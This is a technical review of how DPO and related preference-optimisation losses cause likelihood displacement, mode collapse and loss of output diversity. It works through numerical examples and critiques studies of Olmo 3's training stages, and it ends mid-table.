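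Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed the difference in a simulation with three responses, but did not test language models. Their dataset contained one comparison for each pair, and the first response won both of its comparisons. They trained for 18,000 steps and repeated each run ten times. DPO converged at every $\beta$ they tried to giving only the first response, while IPO stayed closer to the reference model when $\beta$ was large.

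A drawback of IPO is that it sets the same target margin for every labelled pair, 0.5, which corresponds to a 62% preference under the Bradley–Terry model. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that this pushes the model too hard on nearly tied pairs and too little on pairs with a clear winner.

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) reports that when language models are trained with DPO, their implicit rewards tend towards infinite magnitude in practice. It proposes training the implicit reward to match an explicit reward model fitted to the same data, so that each pair has its own target. It also reports that the probability of even the chosen responses sometimes falls to near zero. One-sided labels alone do not explain this, because $h$ can go to infinity when only the rejected response's probability goes to zero.

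### Responses that nobody compared

Suppose that a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with reference probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Labellers compare only A with B, and they prefer A in 60% of comparisons. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is lowest when the odds of A against B are $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1. These labels are not one-sided, so the minimum is finite. But, as in the earlier example of incomplete comparisons, any probability for C is compatible with the minimum:

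| Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | DPO loss | Reverse KL | Equivalent number of equally likely responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.973 | 0.017 | 0.01 | 0.673 | 0.78 | 1.2 |
| 0.674 | 0.012 | 0.314 | 0.673 | 0.45 | 2.0 |
| 0.010 | 0.0002 | 0.99 | 0.673 | 1.55 | 1.1 |

The middle row shows the model closest to the reference of all the models that minimise the loss. A separate KL penalty could favour it over the other two, but the DPO loss is the same for all three. The data therefore determine neither the content of the outputs nor their variety.

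In practice, the starting point and the optimiser determine which of these solutions training reaches. In a model with one adjustable score per response, training on A and B leaves C's score unchanged, so C would end with a probability of 6%. In a real network, training on A and B changes weights that also affect C's score, so that score could rise or fall.

Song and colleagues prove a stronger version of this point. They consider a reference model that produces only two of three responses, and a DPO model whose implicit reward is slightly too low on both. With $\beta = 0.1$, an error of 0.01 in the implicit reward multiplies both probabilities by $e^{-0.1}$. Because probabilities must sum to one, the missing 9.5% goes to the third response. The reference model never produces that response, so the reverse KL is infinite. In the example above, by contrast, C has a reference probability of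 0.2, so the reverse KL cannot exceed 1.61. Real language models fall between these cases, which is why the coverage condition is so hard to meet in practice.

IPO does not solve this problem. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) states that the squared loss ensures regularisation towards the reference model. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), however, argues that the loss controls only the ratio between the two responses in a pair, so the KL constraint can still fail. This objection is correct where the preference data have gaps. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues themselves show that if one of three responses never appears in a comparison, infinitely many models minimise the IPO loss. Song and colleagues also extend their own negative result to IPO.

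To fill the gap, Song and colleagues propose hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which applies the DPO loss to the labelled pairs and an explicit reverse KL penalty to responses that the model generates during training. They compared it with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters and one pass through the data. The penalty restrained the models more than the DPO loss alone did, lowering the reverse KL from 44.9 with DPO to 27.1 with HyPO for the smaller model and from 69.0 to 49.0 for the larger one, averaged over three runs. Win rates, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 42.2% to 46.4% for the smaller model and from 44.4% to 50.5% for the larger one.

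### Why chosen responses can become less likely

The gradient of the DPO loss allows a step to make both responses in a pair less likely. To see when this happens, let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities with respect to the weights. The step moves the weights in the direction $g_w - g_l$. For a small step size $\eta$, which here includes $\beta$ and the pair's weight, the changes are approximately

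$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \approx \eta\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big)$$

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_l) \approx \eta\,\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

The gap between the chosen and rejected log-probabilities grows by $\eta\,\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative. But the chosen response becomes less likely whenever $g_w \cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. For example, if $g_w = (1, 0)$, $g_l = (2, 1)$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the chosen log-probability falls by 0.1 and the rejected one by 0.3, so the loss improves even though both responses become less likely.

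*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2025) calls this fall likelihood displacement. According to *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026), the earlier paper showed that the similarity between the network's internal representations of the two responses predicts which datasets are at risk. This agrees with the formula, since similar representations tend to make the gradients overlap.

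Likelihood displacement is not always harmful. Song and colleagues describe a case with three equally likely responses whose scores depend on two shared features, with values (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). Suppose labellers compare only the second and third responses and prefer the second. Training then increases the first feature's weight and reduces the second's. If each weight changes by 2, the first response's probability rises from 33% to 87%, while the preferred response's falls from 33% to 12%. This is an improvement if the first response really is the best, as the pattern in the features suggests, but otherwise the model has concentrated probability on a response that nobody judged.

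According to Li and colleagues' summary of *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025), lowering the probability of rejected tokens tends to "squeeze" the lost probability towards tokens that the model already favours. This happens because of the softmax function, which converts the network's scores into probabilities. A gradient step that lowers one token's log-probability also raises every other token's score in proportion to that other token's current probability.

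Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, and training pushes down the last one. With a step size of 1, the first token's score rises by 0.60 and the second's by only 0.30. After three such steps, the probabilities are 0.86, 0.12, 0.02 and 0.0001. The leading token has gained 26 percentage points, mostly from tokens that were not labelled as rejected, since the rejected token had only one point to lose. The distribution has narrowed from the equivalent of 2.5 equally likely tokens to 1.6. A DPO step also pushes up the chosen response, which can offset this effect.

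Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, argue that rejected responses dominate the loss. They plot the loss for a pair with reference probabilities of 0.4 for the chosen response and 0.1 for the rejected one. Raising the chosen response's probability from 0.4 to 1 adds only $\log 2.5 = 0.92$ to $h$. Lowering the rejected response's probability from 0.1 to 0.01 adds 2.30, and there is no limit to what further reductions can add. The model can therefore minimise the loss without making the chosen response any more likely.

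The argument is weaker for long responses. If a chosen response has a probability of $10^{-20}$, its log-probability can rise by 46 before reaching its upper limit, so the limit hardly matters. Cho and colleagues also claim that updates become unbounded as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, because the derivative of the loss contains the reciprocal of that probability. But training changes the network's scores, and the derivative of a small probability with respect to its own score is roughly proportional to the probability. The two factors cancel, so the update stays bounded.

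Their experiment showed the predicted pattern. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Under DPO, the log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell, with the rejected ones falling faster. The total probability of the two responses also fell, so the model must have moved probability to responses outside the pairs. Normal training uses far fewer passes, so the experiment shows that the loss permits this shift but not that it usually happens.

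Cho and colleagues propose Bounded-DPO, which replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture of the trained and reference models' probabilities. If the mixture is half of each, lowering the rejected response's probability can add at most $\log 2 = 0.69$ to $h$, so any further increase in $h$ must come from the chosen response. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, Bounded-DPO scored 27.2 to DPO's 25.3 with a 0.5-billion-parameter model and 74.3 to 72.7 with a 7-billion-parameter model, with one run per setting. However, Bounded-DPO does not protect variety, because the loss for a single pair is lowest when the model gives the chosen response a probability of 1 (their first theorem).

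### A shared shift in the hidden states

Li and colleagues trace an extreme form of mode collapse to the network's final hidden states, the vectors from which the output layer computes a score for every possible next token. After preference training, these vectors had moved in much the same direction at every position, for every prompt, and for both chosen and rejected responses. They call the average movement the common-mode offset.

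Their main experiments used a ranking loss rather than DPO. This loss scores each response by its average log-probability per token and has no reference model. They trained Llama-2-7B on 5,383 lists of four responses about driving, ranked by how severe the physical consequences would be. The trained model put the best response first in 99.5% of 600 unseen lists. But 89% of the probability that training moved away from the base model's predictions went to a single meaningless token, "textt", and 96% of the trained model's samples were degenerate. Of 17 base-model lineages with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 14 collapsed within six times the basic training budget. Twelve collapsed onto a single token, and the other two repeated forms of one word, such as "crash".

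The loss barely penalises the shift because the shift affects both responses in a pair about equally. Suppose the shift adds 40 to the score of one token, whose probability was $e^{-25}$, and leaves the other scores unchanged. That token then takes nearly all the probability, and the log-probability of every other token falls by about 15. The fall is the same in chosen and rejected responses, so the difference between their average log-probabilities doesn't change. In four collapsed models, the shift lowered both averages by 15 to 65 but changed the gap between them by only 0.2 to 2.7.

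Li and colleagues also added the offset to the hidden states of an untrained base model. This made the same token dominate the output on every test prompt, while random shifts of the same size did not. Subtracting half of the offset's effect on the token scores of the collapsed Llama-2 model reduced the share of degenerate outputs on 60 prompts from 100% to 0%. These results are strong evidence that the offset causes the collapse. The collapse also differs from the squeezing effect, because the winning tokens were typically ones to which the base model had assigned extremely low probability.

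The collapse can happen only if the offset raises a token's score by more than the base model's preference for its own leading token. The table gives the ratio of these two quantities for several losses, each used to train Llama-2-7B on the UltraFeedback pairs. SimPO is a variant of DPO that uses average log-probabilities, has no reference model and adds a target margin. The win rate is the share of prompts on which a public reward model preferred the trained model's response to the base model's.

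| Loss | Training budget | Ratio | Degenerate samples | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | 1× | 1.92 | 99% | 25% |
| Per-token ranking with a reference model | 1× | 1.91 | 99% | 26% |
| SimPO, all weights trained | 1× | 0.33 | 0.7% | 10% |
| SimPO, all weights trained | 3× | 1.29 | 80% | 7% |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 1× | 0.08 | 3% | 68% |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 3× | 0.12 | 1% | 66% |

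The reference model does not seem to be why standard DPO avoided collapse, since adding one to the per-token loss made almost no difference (second row). Li and colleagues instead credit the point at which each loss effectively stops pushing the two responses apart. They define this as a margin of 5, where a pair barely affects training. The per-token loss they used reaches that margin only with a gap of 42 per token. DPO sums over the whole response, so with $\beta = 0.1$ and an average of 182 tokens it needs a gap of only about 0.3 per token.

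This explanation is probably incomplete. Li and colleagues also trained DPO models with $\beta$ as low as 0.0003, which by the same calculation puts the stopping point at about 92 per token. But in that set of runs, only the per-token loss pushed the ratio above 1. Some other property of DPO, or the limited length of training, must have prevented the collapse at very small $\beta$.

Good ranking accuracy did not indicate good outputs. Across 17 training runs of Llama-2-7B on UltraFeedback, which are separate from the 17 lineages, the rank correlation between accuracy on unseen pairs and win rate was −0.78, or −0.79 with a second reward model. But much of this correlation comes from differences between the losses the runs used. The three DPO runs had accuracies of 0.63 or 0.64 and win rates between 66% and 68%, while the SimPO runs had higher accuracies but win rates of 10% or less. The correlation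 therefore does not show that a DPO model gets worse as its ranking improves.

To prevent collapse, Li and colleagues subtract the offset when computing the loss on rejected responses, so that increasing the offset no longer lowers those responses' scores. They then penalise the offset's length, its largest effects on token scores, or both. In the main tests they also included a supervised term that raises the probability of the chosen response. None of the four base models collapsed at up to three times the basic budget, and ranking accuracy stayed between 0.94 and 0.96. On Llama-2, the supervised term alone left 71% of the displaced probability on one token. At six times the basic budget, tested on two OLMo models, the original penalties no longer prevented collapse. Adding a penalty on the remaining movement of the hidden states restored one model but not the other.

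### Whether ordinary training stays near the reference model

One reply is that real training never reaches these limits. Developers stop early, use small learning rates, and often update the model through low-rank adapters, which add a small number of trainable weights and leave the original ones frozen. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a way to limit overfitting but do not test it. Cho and colleagues write that real models tend to stay near the reference even under aggressive training, but in their 100-pass experiment, DPO deviated significantly from it.

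Li and colleagues' DPO runs provide the best support for the reply. After nine passes through the data, the model still produced almost no degenerate samples, and about three quarters of the displaced probability had gone to the base model's ten most likely tokens. Starting from a supervised fine-tuned model may also help, since SimPO did not collapse from such a start even with three times the basic budget, although its quality declined.

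Smaller learning rates seem to delay collapse without preventing it. In two runs that trained all of Llama-2's weights with the per-token loss, collapse began when the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far reached about $1.7 \times 10^{-4}$, although one run used twice the learning rate of the other. From this, Li and colleagues predicted that a third run would collapse between steps 200 and 300, and it collapsed at step 250. Early stopping would have prevented all three collapses, but ranking accuracy does not show when to stop. The margin is also a poor guide, because collapse began at widely different margins in different base models.

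Low-rank updates also failed to prevent collapse under the per-token loss. Changing the adapter rank from 8 to 128 affected only when it happened. In Song and colleagues' summarisation experiment, DPO with low-rank adapters reached a reverse KL of 44.9 for the smaller model after only one pass through the data. A typical output of such a model is about $10^{19}$ times as likely as under the reference model. At that distance, Skobelev and colleagues' bound on changes in variety is too loose to exclude any change.

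These results conflict less than they seem to, because closeness depends on whether one measures single tokens or whole responses. The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so a KL of 44.9 averages at least 0.85 per token. A model can change modestly at each token and remain fluent while its distribution over whole responses changes greatly. That distribution determines how much repeated answers to a prompt differ, and none of these experiments measured it. Li and colleagues looked for repetition within a sample and generated one sample per prompt for their reward models, so a model that gave the same fluent answer every time would have passed their tests.

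## The view that training data decides how much variety survives

If SFT has already taught a model to give nearly the same answer every time, keeping DPO close to that reference model preserves little variety. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the training data determines the loss of variety. They measured output diversity after every stage of Olmo 3's training and compared two series of models that went through the same stages with different data. One series lost most of its variety during SFT, while the other kept more of it until DPO. Karouzos and colleagues also criticise earlier work for blaming particular methods without separating their effects from those of the data.

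### Thirteen checkpoints from one base model

All thirteen models have 7 billion parameters and descend from the same pretrained model, which serves as the baseline.

The three Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their SFT data was about 2.3 million reasoning traces with answers, all from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The next stage was DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs, followed by reinforcement learning with a version of GRPO that has no KL penalty and rewards answers that pass an automatic check.

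The three Instruct models answer directly. Their SFT started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint and used about 2.2 million examples without reasoning traces. These examples came from more sources, including several GPT models. Their 260,000 DPO pairs used the same pool of prompts as Think's, with the thinking mode disabled, plus multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model. The reinforcement learning stage was the same as Think's.

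The developers trained the remaining six models, called RL-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT or DPO. The rewards were for mathematics, code, instruction following or a general mixture.

Karouzos and colleagues tested the models on fifteen tasks: three in summarisation, three in programming, four in reasoning, two in instruction following, one in story writing, and two sets of user conversations meant to show whether a model imposes one perspective. They sampled sixteen responses to each prompt, with 500 prompts for most tasks, and deleted the reasoning traces so that they scored only the final answers. They also tested the Think models with reasoning switched off by supplying an empty reasoning block.

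The study's main measure is semantic diversity (the embedding distance), expressed as a share of the base model's score. Lowering the base model's temperature from the recommended 1.0 to the study's 0.6 reduced that model's semantic diversity by 11% on average, much less than training did.

### Where each series lost its variety

The table gives the average change over the fifteen tasks, in percentage points of the base model's semantic diversity.

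| Series | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no SFT | no DPO | −7 | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues summarise this as Think collapsing at SFT and Instruct at DPO. The summary is misleading for Instruct, which lost more diversity at SFT than at DPO, both on average and on nine of the fifteen tasks. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it lost 73 points at SFT and 4 at DPO. On TruthfulQA, however, it lost 8 points at SFT and 48 at DPO.

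The figures for Instruct's SFT also compare it with the base model, although it started from the Think checkpoint. Compared with that checkpoint, this second round of SFT increased semantic diversity on thirteen of the fifteen tasks. The next table shows each step separately for ten of the tasks, again in points of the base model's score.

| Task | Think SFT | Think DPO | Instruct SFT, from the Think checkpoint | Instruct DPO |
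|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −66 | −13 | +59 | −48 |
| MATH, algebra | −63 | +5 | +53 | −42 |
| CRUXEval (code reasoning) | −60 | −8 | +51 | −63 |
| CNN/DailyMail (news summaries) | −70 | −8 | +50 | −53 |
| XSum (one-sentence summaries) | −80 | −6 | +43 | −44 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −64 | −6 | +26 | +21 |
| PRISM (contested topics) | −75 | −3 | +10 | −11 |
| WritingPrompts (stories) | −56 | −6 | +7 | −9 |
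| HumanEval (programming) | −73 | −7 | +1 | −4 |
| WildBench (user requests) | −52 | −2 | −9 | −2 |
| Average of all fifteen | −62 | −4 | +24 | −23 |

DPO removed roughly as much diversity as the second round of SFT had restored, both on average and on most individual tasks, with GSM8K the clear exception. On XSum, for example, the embedding distance was 0.090 after Think's SFT, 0.282 after Instruct's SFT and 0.083 after Instruct's DPO.

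This pattern supports the claim that the effect of DPO depends on what the model learned beforehand. Karouzos and colleagues did not examine how the responses differed, so it is unclear what kind of variety came back. If the additional sources taught the model several formats for the same answer, preference pairs that consistently favour one format would remove that variety.

The RL-Zero models kept most of the base model's variety, but most of them also changed little otherwise. They answered between 50% and 61% of GSM8K questions correctly, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model, and a judge model preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. Where reinforcement learning did teach a new skill, the effect on variety differed between models. One model went from solving almost no HumanEval problems to solving 67%, and its correct programs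 were more alike than the base model's (0.071 against 0.123). Another improved from 45% to 60% on an instruction-following test, and its correct responses became slightly more varied.

### Why a narrow reference model leaves DPO little to remove

Part of the explanation is that the KL-constrained optimum rescales the reference model's probabilities. A response that the reference model almost never gives has almost no probability to lose. The table shows the result for a broad and a narrow reference model with $\beta = 0.5$.

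| Reference probabilities | Equivalent number of equally likely responses | Rewards | Optimal probabilities | Equivalent number at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 2.8 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.78, 0.17, 0.04 | 1.9 |
| 0.96, 0.03, 0.01 | 1.2 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.987, 0.011, 0.001 | 1.1 |
| 0.96, 0.03, 0.01 | 1.2 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.86, 0.07, 0.07 | 1.6 |

The preferences in the first two rows are identical, but the broad model loses the equivalent of almost one response and the narrow model about a tenth of one. In the last row, the labels favour responses that the narrow model rarely gives, so preference training makes it more varied. This may explain why DPO increased Instruct's diversity on GSM8K and slightly increased Think's on the three mathematics and programming tasks. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO can partly correct a collapsed SFT distribution.

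They explain the mechanism differently. They write that in a collapsed model the chosen and rejected responses both lie near the mode, so the gap between their implicit rewards is small and so is the gradient. But the DPO gradient gives more weight to a pair with a small gap than to one whose chosen response already has a much higher implicit reward. Two similar responses would still produce a small step, because their log-probability gradients would largely cancel. That cancellation depends on the responses being similar, and responses written by other models can differ widely even if the reference model's own answers do not.

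Lack of variety is also unlikely to be the only reason that DPO affected Think so little. Think entered DPO with 38% of the base model's diversity and lost about a tenth of that, whereas Instruct entered with 62% and lost more than a third, so DPO does not remove the same fraction from every model. The pairs may account for some of the difference. Instruct's pairs had the thinking mode disabled, which implies that Think's included reasoning traces. Because the DPO loss sums log-probabilities over the whole response, Think's training may have acted mostly on the reasoning, which the diversity scores leave out.

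### Errors removed and variety lost among correct answers

A model that stops making mistakes gives less varied answers, since there are usually more ways to be wrong than right. To separate this effect from other losses of diversity, Karouzos and colleagues marked every response as correct or incorrect on six tasks with checkable answers. They compared the semantic diversity of all sixteen responses with that of the correct ones alone. If the model had lost only its errors, the diversity of its correct responses would be unchanged.

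The table shows the results of this test for the base model and the final Instruct model. The last column is the loss among correct responses divided by the loss among all responses.

| Task | All responses, base | All responses, Instruct | Correct responses, base | Correct responses, Instruct | Share of the loss found among correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instruction following) | 0.349 | 0.154 | 0.333 | 0.155 | 91% |
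| MATH, algebra | 0.146 | 0.057 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.078 | 0.135 | 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.291 | 0.069 | 0.196 | 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH, geometry | 0.198 | 0.101 | 0.145 | 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 | 0.093 | 0.123 | 0.091 | 10% |

Karouzos and colleagues attribute 83% of the diversity loss on IFEval to genuine narrowing, compared with 57% to 64% on mathematics and less than 10% on HumanEval. Their text gives 38% for MBPP, but their scores imply a little over 60% for both Instruct and Think, so 38% is probably the share that comes from removing errors. This changes their conclusion about programming. HumanEval supports the idea that the loss comes mostly from removing errors, but on MBPP most of it appears to be genuine narrowing, as in mathematics.

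A structural measure, which compares the syntax trees of correct programs, gives similar results. A syntax tree represents how code is built from its parts. On MBPP, the average distance between trees fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.69 for Instruct and 0.59 for Think. On HumanEval, it was 0.59 for both the base model and Instruct, and 0.53 for Think.

The split is only approximate, because each model's score for correct responses covers only the problems it solved at least twice. The base model solved few HumanEval problems, and probably the easier ones, so the models are compared on different sets of problems. Easy problems may allow fewer distinct solutions, in which case the true narrowing on HumanEval is larger than 10%.

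Karouzos and colleagues also measured how much majority voting over its sixteen answers improved each model's accuracy. On GSM8K, voting raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points, to 80%, and Think's by 0.4 points, to 93%. They attribute Think's small gain to its near-identical answers, but a model already right 93% of the time could gain at most 7 points. Their comparison of two equally accurate models is more informative. On MATH algebra, the Think model with reasoning switched off and the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics both answered about 49% of questions correctly. Voting added 7 points for Think and 15 for RL-Zero, whose correct answers were about twice as varied. RL-Zero also found the right answer at least once on 79% of the questions, against 68% for Think, so its larger gain may reflect wider knowledge as well as variety.

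### What differed besides the data

No experiment in the study changed only the data. The two SFT datasets differ in the number of teachers, but also in whether they include reasoning traces and function calls. Instruct also went through SFT twice, while Think went through it once. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that Instruct's recovery could partly be a general effect of retraining a collapsed model. The DPO pairs differ too, so Instruct's larger loss might come from its pairs rather than from the model's state before DPO. The researchers consider that earlier state more important but did not test this, for example by training both SFT models on the same pairs.

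They did test whether reasoning before answering makes the answers less varied. Switching reasoning off left Think's diversity almost unchanged in mathematics and on contested topics, which suggests that the lack of variety is in the model's weights. Their scores show a clear recovery in summarisation, although they report that diversity did not recover on any task. Think's embedding distance rose from 0.16 to 0.32 on summaries of Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.35, and from 0.09 to 0.22 on summaries of news articles. Quality fell at the same time. A judge model preferred 13% of the Reddit summaries to the reference summaries, down from 38%, and 50% of the news summaries, down from 98%. Some of the recovered variety may therefore consist of poor summaries.

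Karouzos and colleagues defend a narrower conclusion in their discussion than in their abstract. Because Think and Instruct end at nearly the same level of diversity, they infer that data composition affects when and how sharply a model reaches that level, but not what the level is. They write that raising it appears to require changes to the algorithm, which accepts much of the case for explanations based on DPO's objective. However, the similar final levels are also weak evidence about the algorithm's role, because both series descend from the same Think checkpoint and may have inherited their low diversity from its SFT data.

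One of the algorithmic changes they suggest is removing the KL penalty, as in RL-Zero. But RL-Zero also skipped SFT and DPO, so its variety can't be credited to the missing penalty. The reinforcement learning stages of Think and Instruct had no KL penalty either, and they changed average diversity by only +4 and −5 points respectively.

A direct test would be to fine-tune copies of one base model on the same prompts, with answers from one, two or ten teachers depending on the copy, and then train each copy with DPO on the same preference pairs and with the same $\beta$. If the copies still differed in output variety after DPO, the fine-tuning data would have determined how much variety survived. If they were equally varied, DPO or its preference pairs would be the limiting factor.

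### Other measurements by stage

The clearest contrary result comes from *Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025), a study of story writing. It compared the training stages of OLMo and OLMo 2, two earlier models from the same family, also with 7 billion parameters. The researchers took 53 story ideas from a Reddit forum, each with at least 50 stories by human writers, and generated 50 stories per idea. Base models often fail to write a story at all, so the researchers supplied the first twenty tokens of a different human story each time.

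They found that SFT and DPO both reduced diversity, that DPO caused most of the loss, and that the final stage of reinforcement learning had little effect. In Olmo 3, by contrast, SFT reduced the base model's diversity by 49 to 56 points on prompts from the same forum, and DPO reduced it by only 6 to 9.

Differences in measurement may explain part of the disagreement. Peeperkorn and colleagues computed the Vendi score and a related entropy measure for each story idea, and both declined step by step. The steep drop at DPO appeared in recall and MAUVE, which pool the stories for all the ideas and so don't measure per-input diversity. Recall is the share of human stories that lie close to some generated story in an embedding space. It falls when generated stories become more alike, but also when they move away from the way people write on that forum. MAUVE compares the overall distributions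 of human and generated text and cannot separate quality from variety.

The models may also differ. If OLMo and OLMo 2 had more variety after SFT than Olmo 3, DPO had more to remove, as Karouzos and colleagues would predict. But each study followed models that had already been trained, so neither can show that the SFT data caused the difference.

Karouzos and colleagues also cite their earlier paper, *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026), which studies models applied to a different kind of text from the one they were tuned on. They summarise it as finding that the strategy for adapting a model to the new domain mattered more than the choice of alignment objective. This fits the view that the method is not decisive, although an adaptation strategy involves more than the choice of data.

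Peeperkorn and colleagues found evidence that some of the lost variety can be recovered without retraining. At each generation step, they discarded the tokens least likely under the tuned model, then averaged the log-probabilities of the tuned model and its base model. If tuning had multiplied the base model's token probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$, this average would multiply them by $\exp(r/2\beta)$, which has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. Diversity within each story idea rose modestly but significantly for four of the five model families they tested, with no loss of quality on their measure. Karouzos and colleagues write that changes at inference time alone cannot address the collapse, but they tested only one such change, switching off reasoning.

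### Fine-tuning can increase variety as well as reduce it

If data determine variety, SFT on varied data should make a narrow model more varied. Skobelev and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning four instruction-tuned models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on human answers to three large opinion surveys. They gave each model a demographic description, a survey question and the answer options. They then divided the chance that two of the model's answers match by the chance that two real respondents from that group agree. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as the people it imitates, and a higher ratio means it is less varied.

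Three of the four models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After roughly 3,000 training examples, all four were within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. But training on small datasets could move a model further from the human level. The model that started closest to it rose to a ratio of 2.2 on one survey before the ratio fell again.

On programming problems, two of the four starting models wrote programs that were more alike than accepted human solutions, and the other two wrote programs that were more varied. SFT on human solutions moved all four towards the human level of variety.

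Skobelev and colleagues also explain why SFT has no fixed tendency towards narrowness. Let $p$ be the target distribution, $q$ the model's distribution after training on a random sample, and $b$ the average error, $\mathbb{E}[q] - p$. The expected chance that two of the model's answers match is then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_a q(a)^2\Big] = \sum_a p(a)^2 + \sum_a \mathrm{Var}\,q(a) + \sum_a b(a)^2 + 2\sum_a p(a)\,b(a)$$

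The variance and the squared error can only make the model look narrower than the target. Suppose people split evenly between two answers, and half of the training samples lead to a model that answers 70 to 30 while the other half lead to 30 to 70. The models are right on average, but two answers from either model match 58% of the time, compared with 50% for people. The last term can be negative, and the model can then be too varied. If people split 90 to 10 and the model always learns 70 to 30, its answers match 58% of the time, compared with 82% for people.

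These results help explain why Think lost so much diversity at SFT. A model trained to imitate two teachers whose answers are alike will produce similar answers even if the method has no flaw. The survey results are also consistent with the increase in diversity after retraining Olmo 3's Think checkpoint on broader data.

These findings do not apply to DPO. Skobelev and colleagues point out that more data reduces finite-sample error, but not the gap between the KL-constrained optimum and the human distribution. None of their main experiments included DPO, so they leave open whether a model that had learned human variety through SFT would keep it through preference training.

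### Whether the loss does any harm

A loss of diversity matters less if the missing responses were wrong or redundant. Karouzos and colleagues cite Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, for the view that the loss is largely quality control. On this view, a single response from an aligned model can combine information that was spread across several responses from the base model. For example, when asked about compulsory voting, a base model might argue for it in one sample and against it in the next, while the aligned model presents both cases every time. The embedding distance between responses would then fall, even though each response would give the reader more information.

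This could explain some of the loss on questions of opinion, such as the 78% fall in Think's semantic diversity on PRISM. Testing it would require listing the distinct positions across all sixteen responses and checking whether any from the base model's responses had disappeared. The argument applies less well to story writing, since one story cannot include all the other stories the model might have written. It also doesn't help anyone who uses a model to simulate survey respondents, because each answer has to represent one person.

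A separate defence is that preference-tuned models are more diverse than others when one counts only high-quality outputs. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports this, according to Karouzos and colleagues. In the Olmo 3 results, the base model's correct responses were the more varied, but both findings can hold because the average distance between good responses can rise while the number of different good responses falls. If a base model gives two correct answers in sixteen attempts and they have nothing in common, the average distance is large, but a user has only two to choose from. A tuned model whose sixteen correct answers fall into four kinds offers more useful variety at a smaller average distance. On HumanEval, the final Instruct model found a correct program within sixteen attempts for 98% of problems and the base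 model for only 14%, so for most problems the base model's more varied outputs were all incorrect.

Neither defence applies to all the diversity that DPO removed. The table compares the loss of diversity with the change in quality during Instruct's DPO stage. GPT-4.1-mini judged the summaries against reference summaries and the other open-ended responses against the base model's.

| Task | Change in diversity, points of base | Quality measure | Before DPO | After DPO |
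|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | −53 | Win rate | 20% | 95% |
| XSum | −44 | Win rate | 52% | 94% |
| Reddit summaries | −19 | Win rate | 72% | 70% |
| PRISM | −11 | Win rate | 84% | 93% |
| WritingPrompts | −9 | Win rate | 93% | 97% |
| MATH, algebra | −42 | Accuracy | 56% | 51% |
| MATH, geometry | −42 | Accuracy | 27% | 23% |

On two of the summarisation tasks, quality improved greatly as diversity fell. On the two sets of mathematics problems, accuracy fell along with diversity, and about 70% of the loss in diversity was among correct answers. Removing errors cannot explain that part of the loss, because the model made more errors after DPO than before. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy to 71% in algebra and 43% in geometry, but left diversity close to its level after DPO.

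## Whether DPO favours majority preferences and styles

Diversity scores can show that DPO narrows a model's answers, but not which answers disappear. The amplification formula predicts that minority preferences fade first. Whether this happens in real training depends partly on the definition of "majority", since a response can be popular with annotators, common among the reference model's outputs, or written in a style that tends to be preferred in the preference data.

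### Three kinds of majority

Suppose a model can answer a question in paragraphs or in bullet points, with the same content. At the optimum, the odds of bullet points are their odds under the reference model multiplied by $\exp(\Delta r/\beta)$, where $\Delta r$ is their reward advantage over paragraphs. The reference model's usual style therefore affects the odds directly, while annotators' tastes affect them through the reward. But training infers the reward from recorded choices, which may favour a style that most annotators dislike. For example, if a stronger model wrote most of the bullet-pointed responses, annotators will often choose them for their content.

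In the table, the reference model uses paragraphs 80% of the time, and 60% of annotators prefer paragraphs when the content is identical. But bullet points win 70% of the dataset's comparisons between the two styles.

| What the reward for style reflects | Reward advantage of bullets | Share of bullets at $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 20% |
| Annotators' taste when content is identical | −0.41 | 0.4% |
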